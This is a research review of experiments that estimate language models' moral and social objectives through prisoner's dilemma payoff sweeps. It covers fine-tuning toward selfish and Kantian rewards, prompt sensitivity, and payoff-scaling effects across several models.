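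They also gave each model 24 personas describing what it should care about, which partly tests the method. The estimated weights broadly followed the personas, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game. Intermediate weights were harder to recover. Personas with intended weights of one third and one half on material payoffs produced almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. The models may have failed to follow the personas, or the method may have failed to measure the result, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

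Without a persona, the models seemed generous in 15 one-off choice tasks (ten established and five designed for the study), weighting their own and the other's payoff about equally. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff a weight close to zero. A T* from a simple allocation table may therefore be a weak predictor of how the same model treats a partner in a strategic game.

Abels and colleagues predicted held-out choices better when they estimated preferences and mistakes together than when they assumed a nearly perfect planner and estimated only its preferences. That comparison removed low precision, lapses, discounting and the other mechanisms all at once, so it doesn't show how much lapses alone matter. They also caution that their method doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from mistakes. They used one wording for each game and persona, so they couldn't test how much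 the estimates depend on wording.

### What counts as one observation

The interval of 5.6 to 6.3 treats the 280 answers as independent, which is reasonable for a claim about one model's response to one exact prompt if each answer comes from a fresh session. The interval is too narrow for a claim about the model's behaviour across wordings, because it leaves out variation between wordings, which more answers to the same prompt would not reveal. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier work had found in GPT models.

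*The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives a worked example of correcting for correlated answers. Its 8,830 answers came from 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. This makes the variance about 5.15 times as large as it would be for independent answers (1 + 24.2 × 0.171), so the 8,830 answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

In a sweep with four versions of the prompt at each T and ten answers to each, the same correlation would give a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.171, or 2.5. The interval for T* would widen to roughly 5.4 to 6.5. Even that interval is too narrow if a wording shifts the model's choices in the same direction at every T, because there are then only four independent estimates of T*. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises planning the sample size around distinct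 prompts or runs, not the number of answers. When answers vary more than independent draws would, Schütt and colleagues let the probability of each choice differ between blocks of trials, which widens the intervals to reflect the extra variation.

Asking each question in a fresh session also matters, because the influence of earlier trials can look like a lapse rate. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows this with models of decision-making and data from rats. A language model that sees its previous choices in the prompt could produce the same pattern.

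### Unreadable answers

Some answers are neither cooperation nor defection. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, counted an answer as invalid if the model refused, ignored the required format or gave a value outside the allowed range. They excluded invalid answers, kept asking until they had enough valid ones and recorded the share they excluded. Of 12 published experiments they reviewed, only four reported this share. Abels and colleagues retried invalid answers up to three times before treating them as missing.

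Excluding unreadable answers is safe only if they are equally common whatever the model would have chosen. Suppose that at T = 8 a model defects 27 times, cooperates 3 times and refuses 10 times. The defection rate among valid answers is 90 per cent. If every refusal reflected reluctance to exploit the other player, and so counted as cooperation, the rate would be 67.5 per cent. If every refusal hid a defection, it would be 92.5 per cent. The experimenter should record unreadable answers as a third outcome, report their share at every T, and fit the curve twice, counting them all as cooperation and then all as defection. If T* barely changes between the two fits, the unreadable answers have little effect on the estimate. Coding them only as cooperation would make a model that refuses more often at high T look like a rule-follower.

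Forcing a one-letter answer reduces the problem but may change the model's choice. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, all four models they tested changed their answers significantly in about half of the games.

### Smooth averages of sharp choices

A mix of different sharp thresholds could have produced the results in the worked example, just as it could have produced the human averages that Charness and colleagues found. Suppose each of 40 wordings was used once at each T, and the model followed a perfectly sharp threshold under each wording. The counts would exactly match the table if the threshold was below 3.5 for one wording, between 3.5 and 4 for another, and in the next five intervals for 6, 12, 12, 5 and 2 wordings respectively, with the model still cooperating at T = 12 under the last wording. T* = 5.94 would then be roughly the median threshold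 across wordings, and k would measure how much the thresholds differ, not how randomly the model chooses.

Repeating each wording at T = 6 distinguishes the two explanations. Each wording should produce about half defections if the model's choices are noisy, but nearly all or nearly none if each wording has its own sharp threshold. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that taking one answer per prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with the randomness of sampling.

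Averaging answers across models can be even more misleading. If one model switches at T = 3 and another never switches, their average rises to 50 per cent and stays there, which looks like a single agent that lapses half the time. If two models respond to scaling in opposite directions, their average can be flat. The experimenter should fit each language model and wording separately, or use a hierarchical statistical model that estimates a switching point for each one and how much those points vary.

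## Testing the method on models trained with a known objective

A narrow interval around T* shows that the experimenter has measured the switching point precisely, but not that the switching point identifies the right objective. To check that, the experimenter can run the sweep on an agent whose objective is already known, much as a chemist tries a new contaminant test on deliberately contaminated water before using it on a river.

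The easiest agent to build with a known objective is a short program that calculates its objective from the payoffs and adds random errors. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) simulated players with chosen preferences before its experiment with people, to check whether its games and statistics could recover those preferences. Such a simulation tests the choice of games and the fitting, but it cannot show how well the method works on a language model, which may misread a table or favour one label.

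Instructing a language model to pursue an objective is easy but doesn't always work. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible for itself. In six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, it still cooperated in 98 to 100 per cent of sessions when the other player cooperated.

Training changes behaviour more reliably, but the model may not learn the intended objective. If a sweep disagrees with the training target, either the sweep or the training may have failed. The two studies with the most relevant evidence both have this problem.

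### Four rewards on one matrix

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They used four rewards: the model's own points, the sum of both players' points, a penalty of ξ = 3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and a combination of the model's own points and that penalty. The table gives each reward for an opponent who makes the same move in two consecutive rounds.

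| Opponent | Model | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting whatever the opponent does, so a model could get the maximum reward in every round by always printing the symbol for cooperation, without reading the prompt. The combined reward favours cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, so the model must read the opponent's last move, but none of the four rewards requires it to read the payoffs.

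Because the payoffs never changed during training, the utilitarian reward doesn't determine where the trained model switches. A policy that would defect at any T above 4.5 earns the same training reward as one that would switch at 6 or never switch. The model's choice at T = 9 depends on its earlier training and on whatever shortcut the fine-tuning strengthened.

In Defective Coordination, one of the test games, the two players earn the most in total when both defect, but the utilitarian-trained model kept cooperating. A model would do this if it had learned to answer "cooperate" rather than to maximize the sum of the payoffs. Similarly, when Tennant and colleagues swapped the action symbols or rearranged the payoff matrix at test time, the selfish-trained model began to look moral, probably because it had learned to prefer a symbol that now stood for the other action.

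*MoralReason* (2025), which trains models on moral reasoning instead of final answers alone, objects that the test games in this work were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had generalised. The objection is fair where a model succeeds, since a model that had only learned a habit of cooperating would also succeed in most of these games. It is weaker for Defective Coordination, where the utilitarian-trained model failed even though the format was familiar.

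Brown and Young (2026) provide some evidence on which of several equally rewarded goals an agent tends to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. If language models behave the same way, they are more likely to learn a goal based on an action symbol that appears in every prompt than one based on the sum of two numbers. The order of training may also matter, because a model's latest reward is only part of its history. Tennant and colleagues found that a model trained first on the selfish reward could unlearn its selfish strategy when they switched it to a moral reward.

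A temptation sweep also could not have distinguished the models, even if they had learned the combined and utilitarian rewards. With R = 3 and S = 0, a penalty of 3 gives a fixed-penalty agent the same switching point as a utilitarian. Telling the models apart would have required sweeping another payoff, such as S.

### The Kantian objective

Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs and made two versions of GPT-4o using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained one version on the choices of a selfish agent and the other on those of a Kantian agent, which cares partly about what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

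The idea comes from Alger and Weibull, in *Homo moralis* (2013), a theoretical study of which preferences survive evolution. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight to its own payoff and the rest to "the right thing to do", meaning whatever would give the best payoff if all others did likewise. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, the agent maximises

(1 − κ) × its expected payoff + κ × its expected payoff if the other player followed the same plan.

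They set κ at 0.5. A plan for the sequential game states what the agent does if it moves first, if the other player has cooperated, and if the other player has defected. The agent is equally likely to move first or second, so if both players always cooperate, each has an expected payoff of R. If both cooperate when moving first but defect after the other player cooperates, each has an expected payoff of (T + S)/2.

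The Kantian half of the objective therefore compares 2R with T + S after cooperation, as a utilitarian does. After a defection, a utilitarian cooperates whenever T + S is larger than 2P, but a Kantian whose plan cooperates first can ignore this case in its moral calculation, because two players following the plan would never reach it. Its choice then depends only on its own points, and defecting earns P instead of S.

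### Filtering the training payoffs

Each model learned from 400 examples. Every example had its own T, R, P and S, drawn from the whole numbers between 0 and 100 with T > R > P > S. It also included a worked calculation leading to the best plan. The calculation assumed that 33 per cent of players cooperate when moving first, 28 per cent cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11 per cent cooperate after the first mover defects. These were participants' average guesses about each other in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. The actual rates were 30, 31 and 6 per cent.

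In many prisoner's dilemmas, different objectives lead to the same plan, so an example from one would teach the model little about which objective to adopt. For each set of payoffs, Lu and colleagues worked out the best plan for the target objective and for alternatives such as altruism and inequality aversion. They kept the set only if the target's plan differed from all the others. Of the 400 examples, 320 passed this filter and the other 80 were random.

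One of their examples for the selfish model has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. Moving first, a selfish agent expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. Moving second, it defects whatever the first player did. An agent that also lost 0.4 points for every point it fell behind would expect only about 31 from cooperating first, so it would defect. An altruist would cooperate first, but would also cooperate in reply to cooperation. The selfish plan therefore differs from both of the others in this example.

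The filter makes the *plans* differ, but a selfish second mover still defects in every prisoner's dilemma. All 400 examples therefore taught the selfish model the same two replies, so it could have learned the second mover's part as a constant despite seeing hundreds of different payoffs. Adding games with T below R, where a selfish agent answers cooperation with cooperation, would have fixed this.

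### What people and models chose

Lu and colleagues tested the models on the six prisoner's dilemmas that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to 136 people at Tilburg University. Each model played each game in 50 fresh sessions. The table shows how often second movers cooperated when the first mover had cooperated. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the best choice under the Kantian objective with the beliefs used in training.

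| T, R, P, S | People | GPT-4o | Selfish-trained | Kantian-trained | Kantian target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 15% | 90% | 0% | 32% | Defect |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Defect |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 31% | 98% | 0% | 100% | Cooperate |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Cooperate |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 29% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Cooperate |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 50% | 98% | 0% | 100% | Cooperate |

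(The text of the paper gives R = 55 and P = 20 for the game in which the Kantian-trained model cooperated 32 per cent of the time, but its tables give 45 and 15. The tables also disagree about which of the two games with R = 75 has T = 90, which makes no difference to either trained model's result.)

People responded to the payoffs, but half of them still defected in the last game, where defecting gained them 5 points and reduced the other player's score by 55. GPT-4o hardly responded. The first four rows come close to a sweep of R, but P rises too. T takes only two values, and S changes with it.

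The first row matters most because it is the only game of the six where T + S is larger than 2R. A utilitarian should defect there and cooperate in the other five, so GPT-4o's 90 per cent cooperation rate is good evidence against a strictly utilitarian objective. The first row is also the only one where Kantian training clearly changed how GPT-4o treats a cooperator, because the untrained model already cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time in the other five.

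GPT-4o's replies to defection depended heavily on the prompt. It cooperated with defectors 95 per cent of the time with the instructions that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to people, but 2 per cent of the time with a version that Lu and colleagues had refined for models. An experimenter using only one of these prompts would have classified the model as an unconditional cooperator or a conditional one, depending on the prompt.

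The refined prompt also told the model to choose what it thought would maximise its points, but GPT-4o cooperated anyway. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which had no special training for these games, cooperated with cooperators about 1 per cent of the time. They could have been selfish or just following the instruction, and they are hard to distinguish from the selfish-trained model in this table.

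### A selfish model that gave points back

The zeros in the selfish-trained column look like a complete success. The model's other choices make that doubtful.

The model gave the same plan whatever the payoffs were. As a first mover it cooperated in every session of all six games, including those where a selfish agent should defect. In the game with R = 45, it estimated that about 50 per cent of second movers would reward cooperation and 47 per cent would cooperate even after a defection. Given those estimates, cooperating first was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the filter may be responsible, because it favoured examples in which a selfish agent cooperates first.

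The trust game is an even better test. The first player either keeps a safe payoff or invests. If the first player invests, the second chooses between R for each of them and T for itself with S for the investor. A second mover in the prisoner's dilemma faces the same choice after the other player cooperates, but the game is worded differently. At T = 90, R = 50 and S = 10, the selfish-trained model chose the equal split 82 per cent of the time. Across six trust games it chose the equal split 55 per cent of the time, and more often when T was 90 and S was 10 than when T was 80 and S was 20. In a robustness check without cues about the agent's identity, the figure fell to 9 per cent, so the failure to choose selfishly depends partly on the prompt.

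In the ultimatum game, two players had 100 points to split, and each got 10 if the responder rejected the offer. Under both training targets, the responder should accept every offer in the table, since even the lowest is worth more than 10 points.

| Offer to the second player | GPT-4o | Selfish-trained | Kantian-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 100% | 96% | 66% |
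| 25 | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 54% | 0% | 2% |

The selfish-trained model has a sharp switching point between 25 and 30, but a model with its supposed objective would have none. Its behaviour is further from selfish than that of the untrained GPT-4o, and o3-mini accepted every offer. Lu and colleagues describe the model's overall acceptance rate of 56 per cent as high and consistent with its optimistic beliefs about other players. But a second player who already has an offer doesn't need beliefs about other players to decide, and a selfish player would not turn down 15 points to get 10.

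A sweep confined to prisoner's dilemmas would have classified this model as selfish. That label matches the training objective and the model's behaviour in prisoner's dilemmas, but it poorly predicts what the model does in a closely related game.

### Two checks on the switching points

The payoffs allow two calculations that Lu and colleagues don't make. Both compare a predicted switching point with the range of games the models played.

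#### GPT-4o and a temptation that was too small

Lu and colleagues fitted a model of preferences to GPT-4o's choices in all three kinds of game. It gave GPT-4o a guilt weight β, its dislike of being ahead, of 0.61. After cooperation, such an agent gets R from cooperating. Defecting is worth T − β(T − S) to it. With R = 45 and S = 10, the two are equal when

45 = T − 0.61(T − 10), or 0.39T = 38.9.

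This puts the predicted switch at T = 99.7, above the experiment's largest T of 90. The fit also gave GPT-4o a Kantian weight of 0.05, but including it moves the switch only to about 102. In the other five games, the predicted switch is between 125 and 177.

A guilt weight of 0.61 therefore predicts cooperation in all six games, but so does a rule of cooperating with cooperators whatever the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be applying a fixed rule, and they treat the fitted weights as a summary of behaviour rather than a measurement of real preferences. Raising T to 120 in the game with R = 45 would have been an easy way to distinguish the two explanations, because an agent with that guilt weight should then mostly defect, while an agent following the rule should still cooperate.

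#### The Kantian model's switch in R

For a plan that cooperates first, the training formula says to reward a cooperator when

(1 − κ)q(R − T) + κ(2R − T − S) ≥ 0,

where q is the chance that the other player cooperates first. The selfish part counts only when the agent actually meets a cooperator, so q multiplies it. With κ = 0.5, q = 0.33, T = 90 and S = 10, the condition becomes

0.33(R − 90) + (2R − 100) ≥ 0, or R ≥ 55.7.

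A utilitarian would switch at R = (90 + 10)/2 = 50. The trained model cooperated in 32 per cent of sessions at R = 45 and in all 50 sessions at R = 55, so its switching point lies between those values. That range includes the utilitarian prediction but narrowly excludes the model's own target.

At R = 55 the miss lowers the agent's objective by only about 0.4 points, so a small error in applying the formula could explain it. But the miss is larger under the model's stated beliefs. In that game the model expected 90 per cent of first movers to cooperate, and with q = 0.9 the formula gives a switching point of R = 62.

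The model's replies to defectors are evidence that it wasn't utilitarian, although the sweep of R might lead someone who didn't know about its training to conclude that it was. In the five games where its plan was to reward cooperators, it never cooperated with a defector, and a utilitarian would have done so in all five. This is weaker evidence for the Kantian training than it looks, because the untrained GPT-4o also defected against defectors with the refined prompt.

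The same robustness check without identity cues gives better evidence. At R = 45, the formula's best plan is odd: defect first, defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. (Cooperating first and defecting in both replies is worth almost the same.) The Kantian-trained model gave exactly this plan in every session. A utilitarian with the beliefs used in training would have cooperated first, and a habit of cooperating or copying the other player would not produce the plan either. The training seems to have taught the model something about payoffs, even if the model switches at a slightly wrong value of R. In the same check, it still cooperated with cooperators 94 per cent of the time at R = 55.

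A sweep of P could have separated the Kantian and utilitarian objectives more widely. P has no effect on how a utilitarian replies to cooperation, but it can affect a Kantian's reply, because the Kantian chooses its replies and its first move together. At T = 90, R = 65 and S = 10, the training formula favours cooperating first and rewarding cooperators until P reaches about 47. Above that, it favours defecting in all three situations, even in reply to cooperation. P never exceeded 30 in the six games.

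### Recovering the weights from training

Lu and colleagues also fitted their preference model to the two trained models, so the weights inferred from behaviour can be compared directly with the weights behind the training examples.

| | Guilt weight β | Kantian weight κ |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish target | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish-trained model | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian target | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kantian-trained model | 0.44 | 0.41 |
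| GPT-4o before training | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Training moved one model's Kantian weight most of the way to its target of 0.5. The guilt weight fell in both models but stayed well above zero. In the selfish-trained model, the guilt weight ended up about the same as that of the people in the experiment, and the Kantian weight moved away from the target.

Some of this may be due to errors in the estimates. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act much as it does, because its expected payoff and its Kantian payoff are then nearly the same. They also mention the small training set. But the selfish-trained model shared points in the trust game and rejected good offers in the ultimatum game, so an estimate that fits those choices should not show zero guilt and zero morality. The most likely explanation is that training replaced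 GPT-4o's behaviour in prisoner's dilemmas and changed its behaviour elsewhere in ways that nobody had specified.

### Transfer beyond the training game

Training on other games may generalize more broadly. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games that contained no moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 per cent, but only when the training used repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer.

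That is a problem for using the prisoner's dilemma both to instil an objective and to test for it. The difference may arise because a two-player game offers easy shortcuts, such as copying the other player's last move. A fall in harmful actions still doesn't show what the models learned, since concern for total welfare, a rule against harm and general caution could each produce it.

Neither Tennant and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues varied T while holding the other payoffs fixed, and a limited search found no study that did so on models trained with known moral rewards. The central prediction is that a model trained on joint welfare should switch at T* = 2R − S, and it seems that no one has tested this directly on such a model.

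A fair test would need training games in which the rewarded answer changes with the payoffs. For example, an experimenter could fix S at 0 and train one model on the utilitarian reward and another on own points minus a penalty of 3. The training games would use R = 3 and R = 5, with many values of T on both sides of each switch. Under the utilitarian reward, the best answer changes at T = 6 when R = 3 and at T = 10 when R = 5. Under the penalty reward, it changes at T = 6 and T = 8. The test would then use R = 4, a value absent from both models' training. If each model had learned its objective, the utilitarian model would switch at T = 8 and the penalty model at T = 7. Running the same games on two programs with these objectives written in would show whether the sweep can detect a difference that small.

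## What happens when every payoff is multiplied

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change what a selfish, utilitarian or strict agent does, but it may make an agent with a fixed threshold or a fixed penalty switch. Language models respond to scale in ways that none of these objectives predicts, which makes a scaling sweep a weaker test for thresholds and penalties than it appears. In the largest study, published in *Interface Focus*, Han and colleagues found that all five of their main models changed their behaviour, though not all in the same direction.

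### Five models at ten scales

Han and colleagues had two copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, choosing at the same time in each round. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, stated the number of rounds, and gave the payoffs as penalties for each player to minimise. Before scaling, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by a factor λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000.

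Each prompt also included a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither player saw the other's. Han and colleagues ran every pairing of personas ten times for each model, scale and language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic), for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 choices. The table shows how often each model cooperated at seven of the ten scales. The last column gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest of all ten rates.

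| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 37% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 46% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 87% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 64% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 82% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 63.6 |

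A range can never be negative, so a positive one is not enough to show an effect. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same true cooperation rate at every scale, chance would probably separate its highest and lowest observed rates by about 5 points. Han and colleagues accounted for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. They kept each game's choices together because those choices depend on each other. If scale has no effect, the labels are arbitrary and the real range should be similar to the shuffled ones. For four of the models, none of the 2,000 shuffles gave a range as large as the real one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, about four did (p = 0.0025).

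GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated more at the largest scale than at the smallest, Gemini and Qwen cooperated less, and Claude ended roughly where it started. Averaging the five curves cancels much of this movement. The averaged curve has a range of 15.4 points, while the individual models' ranges average 24.9 points.

Most of the change happened at small scales. Grok's rate varied by 54 points across the five scales from 0.01 to 1 and by 26 points across the six from 1 to 1,000. The other four models also varied more over the lower range, even though payoffs increase only a hundredfold there, compared with a thousandfold over the upper range.

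The payoff scale affected even the first move, when the models had no history to respond to. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales, and Gemini's by 37. In later rounds, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so an early difference could easily persist.

The language of the prompt mattered too. In English, Grok cooperated 14 per cent of the time at λ = 0.01 and 100 per cent at λ = 1,000. In French, Qwen's rate stayed between 33 and 41 per cent. Each single-language rate comes from only 40 games, so chance alone could produce a range of about 10 points. Comparing languages is also imperfect because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

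### A reversal hidden by the average

Claude's average cooperation rate has a small range, but its rate with each persona changed a lot. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the average fell only from 37.9 to 37.1 per cent, while the rate with the cooperative persona rose from about 26 to 47 per cent and the rate with the selfish persona fell from about 50 to 27 per cent. Half the players had each persona, so the two changes almost cancelled out.

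The next table gives the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. At λ = 0.01 and 0.1, no penalty in the prompt was above 1.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

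With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern when the penalties were larger, while Qwen and Grok kept it at every scale. Han and colleagues think the story is the most likely explanation for Qwen and Grok's behavior, since "cooperative" could mean helping the other suspect or helping the interrogators.

The payoff table allows another explanation, which they don't discuss. Suppose a model mistakes the penalties for rewards. The option labelled cooperation then earns more whatever the partner does (10 instead of 6 if the partner defects, 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates). But if both players choose it, they get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by both choosing the other option. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with the roles of the two options swapped. A selfish player would choose the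 option labelled cooperation and a cooperative player would choose the other one, which is the reversal in the table.

This doesn't explain why models would make the mistake mainly with small numbers. But researchers could easily test it by asking a model which outcome is best for it before analysing its choices, or by rewriting the penalties as gains. Han and colleagues checked that their records matched the payoff table, but they didn't check whether the models understood it.

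A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responded to the personas as intended at every scale. Its range was 7.2 points, the smallest of the six. Han and colleagues reported it separately because Google had labelled it a preview and others might not be able to test it later.

### Do thresholds or penalties explain the change?

Han and colleagues used payoffs that let us work out what each objective considered here predicts, although they didn't set out to test these objectives.

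The threshold agent breaks its rule only when keeping it would leave the pair too much worse off. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives the pair a total penalty of 4λ, while defecting gives it 10λ. If the partner defects, cooperating gives a total of 10λ, while defecting gives 12λ. Cooperation is therefore better for the pair in both cases and at every scale, so the threshold agent never has a reason to break its rule. Larger payoffs only strengthen its reasons to keep it. A change in a model's choices in this experiment therefore can't be evidence that the model passed such a threshold.

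A fixed-penalty agent, by contrast, should become less cooperative as λ rises. Defecting on a cooperator saves it 2λ, so if its penalty is 3 points per breach, the saving exceeds the penalty once λ is above 1.5. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok instead became more cooperative.

A fixed penalty for defecting cannot fully explain the results for Gemini and Qwen. Such a penalty matters less as payoffs grow, which fits the overall fall in both models' cooperation between the smallest and largest scales. But it cannot explain why both became more cooperative with the cooperative persona. Gemini's cooperation rate rose from about 62 to 80 per cent with that persona, while it fell from about 96 to 57 per cent with the selfish one. Qwen's rate rose from 3 to 13 per cent with the cooperative persona and fell from 93 to 69 per cent with the selfish one.

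#### When scale changes the noise

A model that chooses partly at random can change its cooperation rate even if its objective stays the same. Suppose a utilitarian follows the logit choice rule with a precision of 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating saves the pair 6λ. It cooperates about 51 per cent of the time at λ = 0.01, when the saving is 0.06, and almost always at λ = 1, when the saving is 6. A noisy selfish second mover would go from cooperating about half the time to almost never. The proof that scaling has no effect therefore applies to which option an agent prefers. It also applies to how often the agent chooses that option, but only if the agent's precision falls as the payoffs grow.

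GPT-5.4 Nano's results in English look much like those of the noisy utilitarian. It cooperated 45 per cent of the time at λ = 0.01, 64 per cent at 0.1 and 85 per cent at 0.25, and stayed near 88 per cent up to λ = 100. In French, however, it started at 75 per cent and fell to 55 per cent at λ = 1. An experimenter who used only English might have concluded that the model was a utilitarian, but the French results don't fit that pattern.

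Grok's results are even harder to explain as noise. In English, it cooperated 100 per cent of the time at λ = 10, 72 per cent at λ = 100 and 100 per cent again at λ = 1,000. The same dip appeared in French, Vietnamese and Arabic. Neither a single switching point nor steadily increasing precision would produce a dip followed by a recovery.

The scale of the payoffs also affects precision in some other tasks, sometimes lowering it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B divide points between two accounts, or between itself and someone else, and found that its choices became less consistent with any single set of preferences as the stakes rose.

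### Four explanations and how to test them

Han and colleagues suggest four explanations, more than one of which could be true.

| Explanation | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The story, persona and goal stay the same while the numbers change, so their relative influence changes | The effect of the persona depends on scale | Remove the story or the persona and keep the payoffs |
| Models represent small fractions differently from whole numbers | Much of the change occurs at or below λ = 1 | Write the same payoffs in words or scientific notation |
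| Companies train their models to follow instructions in different ways | Qwen and Grok respond to the personas in reverse at every scale | Compare an open-weight model before and after instruction training |
| Models imitate how people respond to stakes in the text they learned from | Weak, since human effects are smaller and appear at high stakes | Describe the outcomes by rank, without numbers |

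A small experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite partly tested the second explanation. Writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by 0.7 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and by 1.1 at λ = 1, both easily explained by chance. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed it by 9.6 points (p = 0.0018). Extra zeros therefore don't explain the effect in this model. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model treats fractions and whole numbers differently, because 0.200 is still a fraction.

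The version without numbers would only rank the outcomes, for example by describing defecting alone as the best possible outcome for a player. This version would show how each model behaves when there are no magnitudes to respond to. It couldn't identify a utilitarian model, however, because ranks alone don't determine whether the pair's total payoff is higher when both cooperate or when one exploits the other.

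Removing the persona seems the best place to start, since it had such a large effect. None of these tests would be expensive, as the whole study cost less than $160, including failed runs.

### Earlier experiments with larger stakes

A smaller, earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, using the same payoffs at three scales (λ = 0.1, 1 and 10). As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large less selfish, while Claude showed no clear pattern. These opposite directions agree with the later results. But the paper also reports that total penalties, adjusted for scale, were highest at λ = 0.1 for all the models, which would mean more defection there and is hard to reconcile with Mistral becoming less selfish. Huynh and colleagues also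 suspected that Claude was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale, the same kind of mistake that could explain the persona reversal.

The results were more consistent when the incentives themselves changed. In a three-player public goods game, all three models generally contributed more often as the multiplier on contributions rose from 1.1 to 2.9. A model can therefore respond sensibly to one change in payoffs and erratically to another.

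#### Paying for generosity in yen

*Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) repeated a human experiment on stakes, using four language models in place of people. In the original experiment, 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot games (Yamagishi et al., 2016). In each, two players started with 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep the money or give it to the other player, who would receive double. The students gave less often when the stakes were higher.

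This game suits a test for a fixed penalty because the player's beliefs about what the other player will do don't matter. With a starting sum of X, keeping the money always earns the player X more than giving it away. An agent with a fixed penalty of 150 yen for keeping the money would give at 100 yen and keep at 200 and 400. A utilitarian would give at every stake, since giving always adds X to the pair's total. Yamagishi and colleagues called the students "moral bargain hunters", who do the right thing when it is cheap, which nearly describes the fixed-penalty agent.

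The effect appeared when the same person saw several stakes, but not when different people each saw one. A fixed price in yen should have appeared in both designs, so the students may have been judging each stake against the others. A language model given each stake in a fresh session cannot make that comparison, so it might show no effect even if it imitated people perfectly.

Polachek and colleagues presented the three stakes together, but none of the models behaved like the students. DeepSeek-R1 rarely gave at any stake. An earlier version of the study, *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024), reports the rates for the other three models.

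| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
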